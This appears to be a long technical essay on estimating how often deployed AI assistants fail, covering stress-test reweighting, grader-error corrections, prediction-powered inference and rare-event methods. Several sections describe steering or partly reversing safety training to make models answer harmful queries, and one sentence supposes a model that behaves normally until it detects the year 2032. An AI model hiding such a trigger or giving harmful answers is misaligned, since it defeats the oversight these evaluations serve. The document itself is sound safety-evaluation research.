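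This can work if the two kinds of data overlap in the right way. In the first section's simplest case, hard inputs make up 0.1% of traffic, and the assistant fails on 20% of them and on nothing else. If the stress tests are a fair sample of the hard inputs, each test should have a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 20% × 0.001 = 0.02%, which matches the true failure rate. A set of 10,000 natural inputs would include about 10 hard ones, enough to estimate the weight with a relative standard error of about 32%. With 100,000 inputs, the error would be about 10%.

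The first section also described a case in which hard inputs make up 0.05% of traffic and the assistant fails on 0.01% of ordinary inputs as well. The same method would then give 0.01%, half the true rate. None of the stress tests resemble the failures on ordinary inputs, so no choice of weights could make the estimate include them.

Stress tests also tend to differ from natural prompts in ways unrelated to failure. If a classifier identified the red team's writing as reliably as Fomin's classifier identified prompt collections, it would give almost every stress test a weight near zero. The estimate would then also be near zero, or depend on a few prompts misclassified as natural. A classifier that could only detect role-play would reproduce the 12.7% estimate. The developer could therefore get very different rates for the same assistant by changing the classifier.

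The average weight of the stress tests is a useful check because it estimates the share of natural traffic they cover. An average of 0.001 means that 99.9% of traffic has no counterpart among them. But an average near 1 doesn't prove that the method works, because failures make up only 0.02% of traffic and could all be in a small part that the stress tests miss. To rule that out, the developer would need a good sample of natural failures, which it could use to estimate the rate directly.

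The stress tests are more useful for training the detector that helps choose which natural conversations to label. If training on them raises the share of failures the detector flags from 75% to 99%, the error of the estimate falls from 41% to 14%. The red team's unusual prompts can't bias that estimate, because it uses only labels from natural conversations.

### Active testing

Active testing automates the choice of what to label. The method in *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with a large pool of unlabelled test inputs and a second model, called a surrogate, that predicts the correct answers. Comparing these predictions with the tested model's answers shows where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The method picks an input at random, with probability proportional to the tested model's expected error on it, obtains its label, and can retrain the surrogate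 before picking the next. The final estimate uses the weights that Farquhar and colleagues developed for active learning. Every input keeps a minimum chance of selection, which limits how large the weights can get.

In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Without the weights, the estimates of the models' errors were clearly too high.

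The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model it helps to test. When Kossen and colleagues relied on one neural network's own uncertainty, the estimates were worse than with uniform sampling, because the network assigned high confidence to some of its wrong answers. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and needs less compute.

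In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models, by using a smaller surrogate model and not retraining it. On text classification, their method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with uniform sampling. They also estimate that error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the labels already collected. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. This check would be less reliable for very rare failures, since resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain.

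The results were worse when models wrote free-form answers. Liu and colleagues adapted the method in two ways, but neither beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to very large weights on inputs that the surrogate handled easily but the tested model did not.

They then went back to stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method groups questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then divides the labels among the groups using an approximate version of Neyman allocation. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels, or 22.9% on average. Small differences in their results mean little, though. In one test with 100 labels, the method did better than the theoretical optimum for its own groups, presumably by chance.

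These savings are a poor guide to the developer's savings in the running example, because errors on all these benchmarks are far more common than 0.02%. Groups with failure rates of 10% and 50% have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5, so moving labels between them changes little. With the detector that flags 99% of failures, the standard deviations are 0.14 in the flagged group and 0.0014 in the unflagged group. A good detector can therefore save far more labels when failures are rare, but each failure it misses also distorts the estimate far more.

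Wrong labels can similarly distort the estimate. Berrada and colleagues found that active testing with their larger surrogate performed poorly on one set of film reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model appeared most wrong, 75% had incorrect labels. Removing the reviews with the largest apparent errors solved the problem. In the running example with the 75% detector, if a grader mistakes one good unflagged conversation for a failure, the estimate rises by 116 failures.

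## Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, the grader in the running example has been perfect. Suppose instead that it is a model that flags 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of good conversations (its false-positive rate).

In the natural sample of 100,000 conversations, this grader would flag 18 of the 20 failures and about 100 good conversations. The developer would count 118 failures and report a rate of 0.118%, almost six times the true rate, even though the grader labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly.

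If s is the grader's sensitivity, a its false-positive rate and π the true failure rate, then

measured rate = s · π + a · (1 − π)

The table applies this formula to the same grader at different true rates:

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (stress test) | 18.1% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 0.02% (natural traffic) | 0.118% | 5.9 |
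| 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| 0% | 0.100% | |

The grader slightly understates the failure rate on stress tests and greatly overstates it in natural traffic. At a true rate of about 1%, its misses and false alarms cancel out. When failures are rare, improvements also barely change the measured rate. Halving the true rate from 0.02% to 0.01% would lower the measured rate by only 8%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

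Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate, and explained how to adjust it. Their correction follows from rearranging the formula above:

measured rate = a + (s − a) · π

π = (measured rate − a) / (s − a)

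The grader would report a failure rate of a even if the system never failed, so the correction first subtracts a. It then divides by s − a to account for the failures the grader misses. In the running example, the result is (0.118% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.02%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same formula for model graders, together with a confidence interval.

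The developer doesn't need to know the sensitivity very precisely. If it assumed 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.023%. The false-positive rate matters far more, because the correction subtracts it from a number of almost the same size.

Suppose the developer measures the false-positive rate on the stress-test set, where people have already checked the labels. The grader wrongly flags 4 of the 8,000 good outputs, or 0.05%. With that figure, the corrected rate is 0.076%, still almost four times the true rate. If the developer had estimated the false-positive rate at 0.12%, the corrected rate would have been below zero.

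Chance alone can cause errors this large. A grader with an actual false-positive rate of 0.1% would usually flag between 3 and 14 of 8,000 good outputs. Depending on the count, the corrected rate could fall anywhere from 0.09% to below zero.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and found one false positive among the 32. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives in that group and negative with two.

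Studies of model graders have the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a grader's false-positive rate on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked its grader on 94 negative cases and found three false positives, or 3.2%. It therefore sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. A developer who used the same grader and rule would report a measured failure rate of 0.118% as zero.

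### Why error rates from stress tests don't carry over

A larger stress-test set would reduce the chance error, but the grader's false-positive rate measured on it might still be wrong for ordinary traffic. Many good outputs in a stress test are plain refusals, which a grader can easily recognise as harmless. Ordinary traffic contains crime stories, medical questions and translations of hateful text, where an acceptable answer can look like a failure.

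A medical test's error rates depend on the mix of patients, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) measured this effect for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*. Pathologists followed the same protocol to look for the bacterium in tissue samples from patients in Portugal and Mozambique. The researchers then compared the results with those of a DNA test. The pathologists detected 96.2% of 104 infections in Portugal but only 66.3% of 95 in Mozambique.

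Mild infections, which are easier to overlook, were more common in Mozambique. They made up 20.6% of the infections that both methods detected there, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. They may not explain the whole gap in sensitivity, because the Portuguese patients were shipyard workers and the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients. The pathologists found infections in 63.7% of the Mozambican patients. Dividing by the Portuguese sensitivity to correct for missed infections would raise that only to about 66%, while the DNA test found infections in 93.1%.

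*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) found a similar pattern in a dipstick test for urinary infections. The test's sensitivity was 92% among patients whose symptoms made an infection likely and 56% among the rest, although the 56% figure is very uncertain.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between sick and healthy. A study that recruits obviously sick and obviously healthy people includes few such cases, so the test looks better than it is. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test has a false-positive rate of 3% in such a study and 8% in the general population. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a UCSF course text, warns that studies which recruit the two groups separately tend to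 select clear-cut cases. Developers build stress-test sets in much the same way.

The error can also go in the other direction. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that false positives typically become less common when doctors move a test from high-risk patients to the general population, because most people there are clearly healthy. If a stress test contains many near misses, its false-positive rate could likewise be too high for natural traffic. Another possible reason, from Stanford AIMS Lab, is that some jailbreaks add a suffix to the prompt that makes a model hallucinate answers, which graders may wrongly flag. A developer who took a false-positive rate of 0.2% from such data would get a negative corrected rate. The developer can't know the direction of the error without checking natural conversations.

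### Error rates can change with the model

The grader's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33.0 points. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the effect of that difference.

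Fiedler recommends checking s − a, known as Youden's J, for each model before correcting anything. A value near 1 means the grader separates good answers from bad ones well, and a value near 0 means it does little better than chance. For the biology questions, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the check would have given a clear warning.

When failures are rare, this check can miss the problem. In the running example, J is 0.899 with the true false-positive rate and 0.8995 with the one from the stress tests. Both values look excellent, but the first gives a corrected failure rate of 0.02% and the second gives 0.076%. Small changes in the false-positive rate can also distort comparisons between versions of the assistant. If retraining halved the true failure rate but changed the assistant's style enough to raise the grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the measured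 failure rate would rise from 0.118% to 0.129%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The developer can avoid borrowing error rates by having people label some of the same natural conversations that the grader labelled. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels. In the running example it works like this:

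1. The grader labels the month's 1,000,000 conversations and flags 1,180 of them, or 0.118%.
2. People label a uniform random sample of 10,000 conversations. On average they find 2 failures, while the grader flags about 12 conversations in the same sample.
3. The developer compares the two rates in the sample. The grader's rate is 0.098 percentage points too high.
4. The developer subtracts this difference from the grader's rate for the month, which gives 0.118% − 0.098% = 0.02%.

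The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, because the sample measures the grader's errors on the relevant conversations. But a single estimate can be far off, because step 3 depends on about ten false alarms and two failures, and both numbers vary by chance. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the relative standard error would be 161%. It would be 71% if the developer used only the 10,000 human labels.

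A later version called PPI++ lets the developer choose how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate for the month − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.15, close to the share of the grader's alarms that are real failures. It lowers the error to 66%, only slightly better than using human labels alone.

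Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which answer people preferred. They pretended that only 10% of the human votes were available and tried to recover the share of votes each model had won. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits, aiming for intervals that contained the true share 90% of the time.

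In three of the six combinations of grader and model pair, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true share. PPI++ came close to the 90% coverage target with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 points for the original method. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true share, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and so gave almost no information about it.

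PPI++ was clearly the best of these methods, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with using the human votes alone. The standard formula would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes, so the graders may not have helped. The graders were also poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Failures weren't rare in this test or in the simulations, where the lowest true rate was 10%.

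### Reviewing both flagged and unflagged conversations

A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about 12 that the grader flagged. The developer can do much better by having reviewers label all 1,180 flagged conversations and a random 8,820 of the others. This is stratified sampling, with conversations grouped by the grader's label. The reviewers would find the 180 failures among the flagged conversations and discard the 1,000 false alarms, so the developer would no longer need to estimate the false-positive rate.

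The table compares the methods when the grader labels the whole month:

| Method | Relative standard error with 10,000 human labels | Human labels needed for an error of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, using a uniform sample | 178% | 152,000 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 161% | 118,000 |
| Human labels alone | 71% | 20,000 |
| PPI++ | 66% | 17,300 |
| All flagged and some unflagged conversations | 24% | 3,200 |

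With 152,000 human labels, the developer could count about 30 failures directly and wouldn't need the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction makes more sense when failures are common, or when someone has already measured the grader's error rates on very similar data.

Reviewing only the flagged conversations would take even less work, but the developer would then count 180 failures whether the grader had missed 20 or 2,000. Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical studies usually limit confirmation in the same way, to patients who tested positive.

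For this reason, the estimate would need more than the 3,200 labels in the last row to become informative. Those labels would cover about 2,000 unflagged conversations, and there is a 96% chance that none of them would be a failure. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 1,500 missed failures in the month. To show with 95% confidence that the grader missed fewer than 200, people would have to review about 15,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure. Including the flagged conversations, they would need to label about 16,000. The developer could then say that the failure rate was probably between 0.018% and 0.038%.

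The developer should set the sampling plan before the review starts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume a fixed plan. If reviewers choose the next conversations based on what they have found so far, the developer needs one of the newer methods designed for that.

### When the reviewers are wrong

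All these methods treat the human label as correct. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of the grader's 1,000 false alarms, they would add 100 failures and raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.03%. Such mistakes are likely because many false alarms are borderline. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, reviewers had a false-positive rate of 57.9% on an especially hard set of cases. For clear-cut cases, the study assumes a rate of 5% to 10%. It therefore corrects each group of cases separately and uses a range of error rates instead of a single value.

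Reviewers should also label conversations without knowing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. A second reviewer is especially worthwhile for failures found among the unflagged conversations, because each one has a large sampling weight.

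## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Weighted sampling works in the running example because a month contains 200 failures. Suppose the assistant also has a much rarer and more serious failure, giving usable instructions for making a chemical weapon once in ten million conversations. About 90% of months would contain no such conversation, so even a perfect grader that checked all the traffic would usually find nothing. Finding ten of these failures would take about 100 million conversations, or more than eight years of traffic. A service with a billion conversations a month would have 100 such failures every month.

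### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The natural failure rate is Σ P(x) · f(x), so different patterns of failure can produce the same rate of one failure in ten million conversations. The assistant might always fail on an input that makes up one conversation in ten million, or it might fail once in 10,000 answers to a kind of request that makes up one conversation in 1,000.

If the model rarely produces the failing output, the developer can study the failure by generating more answers to inputs it already has. A month of traffic contains about 1,000 requests of the risky kind, and generating 10,000 answers to one of them would produce about one failure. If the failure instead depends on a rare input, the month's logs probably don't contain that input, and generating more answers to other inputs would never reveal the failure.

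Rare inputs can also become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on today's traffic would be close to zero, and even an accurate estimate of that rate would not predict how the model behaves in 2032.

### Directing tests towards rare inputs

In their 2018 work on rare inputs, Uesato and colleagues tested the humanoid described earlier and a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall. In both cases they trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the agent.

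To find a failure, they drew many natural starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they also had to correct for how they chose the conditions:

1. Draw a starting condition from the natural distribution and keep it with probability √f, where f is its predicted risk.
2. Run the agent from each condition kept, and count each failure 1/√f times.
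3. Multiply the average count per run by the average of √f over natural starting conditions.

The square root comes from the rule for the most precise weighted sample, described earlier.

The savings differed greatly between the two tasks. For the estimates, the table shows how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
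|---|---|---|---|
| Find a car crash (median) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Find a humanoid fall (median) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate of falls | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor needs to identify only one kind of dangerous condition to find a failure, but it must give every kind a reasonable chance of selection to estimate the failure rate. Using 3,100 as the saving for estimating the humanoid's failure rate would overstate the saving by a factor of about 90.

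Uesato and colleagues also reran the conditions in which the agent had failed during training, much as OpenAI reuses conversations that earlier models handled badly. They needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall this way. One of the five humanoids no longer fell in any of the old conditions, although it could still fall in others.

The method assumes that drawing natural inputs takes little time or compute compared with running the agent. A simulator can supply unlimited new starting conditions, but a chat assistant's developer has only logged user conversations. A predictor can rank a million of these by risk, but it can't select an input that isn't among them. If the predictor underestimates the risk of some inputs, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random tests' estimate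 if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

### Rare inputs to language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the same problem in small language models. They defined an input distribution mathematically and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. In importance sampling, they searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted the results to match the original distribution. In activation extrapolation, they fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extended it to the rare case. They found that both methods beat random sampling and that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation.

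According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so the estimate drops to zero. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input. A researcher can calculate this for an artificial distribution, but nobody knows the probability that a customer will send a particular 200-word message. The paper's alternative divides a rare event into more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of four steps has a 1% probability, the event has a probability of one in 100 million.

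### Sampling from a version that fails more often

For rare outputs, the developer can keep the input fixed and change the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, generate answers from a less safe version of the model and apply importance weights to the answers:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(answer) / q(answer)] × y

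Here p is the probability that the original model gives the answer, q is the probability that the less safe version gives it, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The original model gives it 0.01% of the time, and the less safe version gives it 20% of the time. About 100 of 500 answers from the less safe version would be failures. Each would count as p/q = 0.01% / 20% = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

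Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by steering the model's activations. They subtract the average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Too much steering produces answers that the original model would almost never write, so they blend the two versions' probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They use 10% of the test queries to choose the settings.

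Researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it answered each query 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The weighted estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about 0.01% from 500 answers. They checked the method against direct estimates from 10,000 answers per query, but this check is weak for the rarest failures. A query with a true failure rate of 0.01% has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 answers, and the comparison left out queries that produced none. The method also estimated a failure rate of five in a trillion for one query, which 10,000 answers can't confirm.

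The less safe version also has to produce all the important kinds of failure. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.001%. The less safe version produces the first failure 20% of the time but the second only 0.01% of the time. About 95% of samples of 500 answers would miss the second failure and give an estimate of about half the true failure rate. Most of the rest would contain it once and give an estimate about ten times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which makes the less safe version by changing the model's parameters, calls this problem under-coverage.

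Importance weights don't correct the grader's mistakes, so false alarms can still swamp very rare failures.

### Why a rate on harmful queries is not a deployment rate

Angell and colleagues estimate f(x), the failure probability for one input. Averaging f(x) over 313 harmful queries gives a stress-test failure rate for those queries. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such queries are in natural traffic.

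Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. This is the largest of 25 estimates, so it is weak evidence about a typical rewording, but it shows that one version of a request can't represent all the ways users might phrase it.

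To estimate a deployment rate, the developer could apply the method to a random sample of natural conversations and average the results. If one conversation in 1,000 carries a failure probability of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten risky ones. With 500 answers per conversation, the developer would have to grade 5 million answers, compared with about 100 million to count ten failures directly. The estimate would be uncertain by at least 30% because the number of risky conversations in the sample varies by chance. If the failure instead came from one input in ten million, the sample would almost certainly miss it and the estimate would be zero.

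Angell and colleagues leave natural prompts to future work. Failures on most natural prompts are so rare that 10,000 direct samples would not have been enough to check the method.

### Copying promising unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a less safe version of the model. The method starts many answers to one prompt, pauses at several checkpoints, and copies the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure.

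Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001. At a checkpoint, the method sorts them into ten groups and resizes each group to 100 answers, keeping the group's total weight the same. If a group that looks more likely to fail contains only two answers, with a total weight of 0.002, the method copies them until there are 100, each with a weight of 0.00002. It reduces a group of 500 ordinary answers to 100, each with a weight of 0.005. The original model then continues every answer. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the finished answers that failed.

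Any way of grouping the answers gives an estimate that is right on average, because each group keeps its total weight, but poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. The best versions in the study first group answers by the model's internal activations, which can indicate where an answer is heading, and later group them by the grader's score for the text so far.

The rarest failure in the main results was a toxic story from TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Over a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000 for one prompt. That is only about 13 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The best-performing grouping gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000, but across 40 runs with more than 570,000 samples in total. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the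 rate itself.

With the same number of samples per run, direct sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000. The best grouping was therefore about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples, while random grouping was only as precise as direct sampling with less than a fifth as many. The method of Angell and colleagues did worse than direct sampling on this prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, on a single prompt and a tiny model, but it suggests that the 10 to 20 times saving depends heavily on the model and the less safe version.

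They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The lowest rate in the main results there was 0.25%, which direct sampling can measure fairly easily.

Their method lets the developer reuse the answers after changing the definition of a failure. When the researchers broadened the definition of a toxic story for another prompt, the direct estimate was 28.9 in 100,000. Their reused samples gave estimates from 28.5 to 33.0, depending on the grouping. Samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, because that method had targeted the narrower definition.

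### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Partly reversing a model's safety training can make rare failures common enough to measure. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended a model with a less safe version in different proportions. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly in a straight line as the share of the safer model grew. They measured the rate in blends that failed often, then extended the line to estimate the original model's rate. The "30×" in the title refers to distinguishing harmful prompts that the model sometimes answers from those it never answered in 100,000 attempts, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates.

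The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) requires only one batch of graded answers. ALE compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change. Reversing it fully gives the earlier model, and continuing in the same direction gives models that fail more often. ALE then measures, without grading, how far the answers have moved from the earlier model's, and uses this distance to choose a point where the line should still be straight.

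In the researchers' main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through its running time. It failed when it wrote an ordinary comparison instead. At 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. ALE also calculates how quickly each failed answer becomes more likely with another step, and averages these values to get the slope of the line:

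log(rate in the safety-trained model) = log(rate in the batch) − slope × number of steps

If the slope means that the rate falls fivefold with each step, the estimated rate is about 1.7 in 100,000. If it falls only fourfold, the estimate is 5.9 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate a lot over several steps.

Across 41 tests, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Its largest misses were one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. The direct counts also had chance error, since some included as few as five failures.

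Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance weights to the same answers. These estimates don't assume a straight line, but they fail when the altered model doesn't produce the original's failures. In one programming task, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared in the altered model's batch. The importance-weighted estimate was over 70 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. Where the altered model produced nearly all the failing programs, importance weighting was usually more accurate. A large difference between the two estimates is a useful warning, but both can be too low. In one case, ALE's estimate was eight times too low and the weighted one was 24 times too low.

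The tests covered one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. To get a deployment rate, the developer would have to repeat the estimate over natural inputs, as with the method of Angell and colleagues.

### Forecasting the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across inputs instead of across versions of a model. They estimate f(x) for each query in an evaluation set and use the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

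Let f be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log f), and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b

The forecast for a larger n is then ψ = −(log n + b) / a, converted back to a probability. This means −log f shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The example in the table uses base-10 logarithms and, for simplicity, assumes that the line passes exactly through two observed values.

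| One query in | −log f | Failure probability exceeded | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% | Observed |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.001% | Observed |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 0.007% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 0.034% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | 0.13% | Forecast |

The developer would forecast from 1,000 queries that the riskiest query in a million has a failure probability of roughly 0.13%. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment by combining the forecasts for the riskiest queries with the observed failure probabilities of the others.

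In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. To save computing power, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could read from the model's token probabilities. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Across all the tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low.

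In a smaller test, the researchers generated repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error was just 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they generated only 100 or 500 answers per query, so the smallest failure probability they could observe was 0.2%, and the test provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

The method assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. If the developer in the running example fitted the line to stress-test prompts, it would get a forecast for a million more stress-test prompts. If it instead used 1,000 random conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 contained a jailbreak, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing none. The line would then describe ordinary conversations and could greatly understate the risk from jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues did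 not test what happens when the distribution changes.

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their 7,725 rewordings, using a random 30% to predict the largest failure probability in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but most of the queries in the 70% were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%. Forecasting failures on new kinds of requests would be a harder test.

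### How far the tests reach

The table compares the main methods and the lowest failure rates at which the researchers could check them against direct counts.

| Method | What is rare | Main assumptions | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor (Uesato and colleagues) | Inputs | Natural inputs are cheap to draw, and weaker versions fail in similar ways | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Less safe version (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | The developer has the model's weights, and the less safe version produces all the important failures | About 1 in 10,000 |
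| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | Outputs | Partial answers give some indication of where they are heading | 1 in 80,000 for a tiny model, 1 in 400 for Llama-3.1-8B |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Outputs | The developer has two versions' token probabilities, and the log failure rate follows a straight line | A few in 100,000 |
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | High-risk inputs | Evaluation queries come from deployment, and the tail keeps its shape | Up to 1,000 times more queries than in the evaluation |

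None of these checks covers failure rates as low as one in ten million. But the developer may not need a method that works at that rate if it can separately measure how common the risky requests are and how often the assistant fails on them. A request that appears in one conversation in 1,000 is easy to count in the logs, and a failure probability of one in 10,000 is within the range that Angell and colleagues tested. Multiplying the two gives one failure in ten million conversations without extrapolating either figure.

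This doesn't help with an unknown input that appears once in ten million conversations.

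## How well stress tests and replayed traffic predict deployed rates

The methods so far estimate the failure rate of a system that people already use. A new version has no traffic before its release, so its failure rate has to be forecast. The developer can base the forecast on stress-test results, assume that the old version's rate will continue, or replay old conversations through the new version and count the failures. Williams and colleagues compared all three methods at OpenAI and call the replay method deployment simulation.

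### The five steps

To forecast the failure rate of a new version, the developer in the running example would do the following:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of recent user turns from the old version's traffic. Keep each conversation up to the user's message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new version write the next reply, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
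4. Add these to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new version's real traffic and compare the results.

The new version writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would have responded to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

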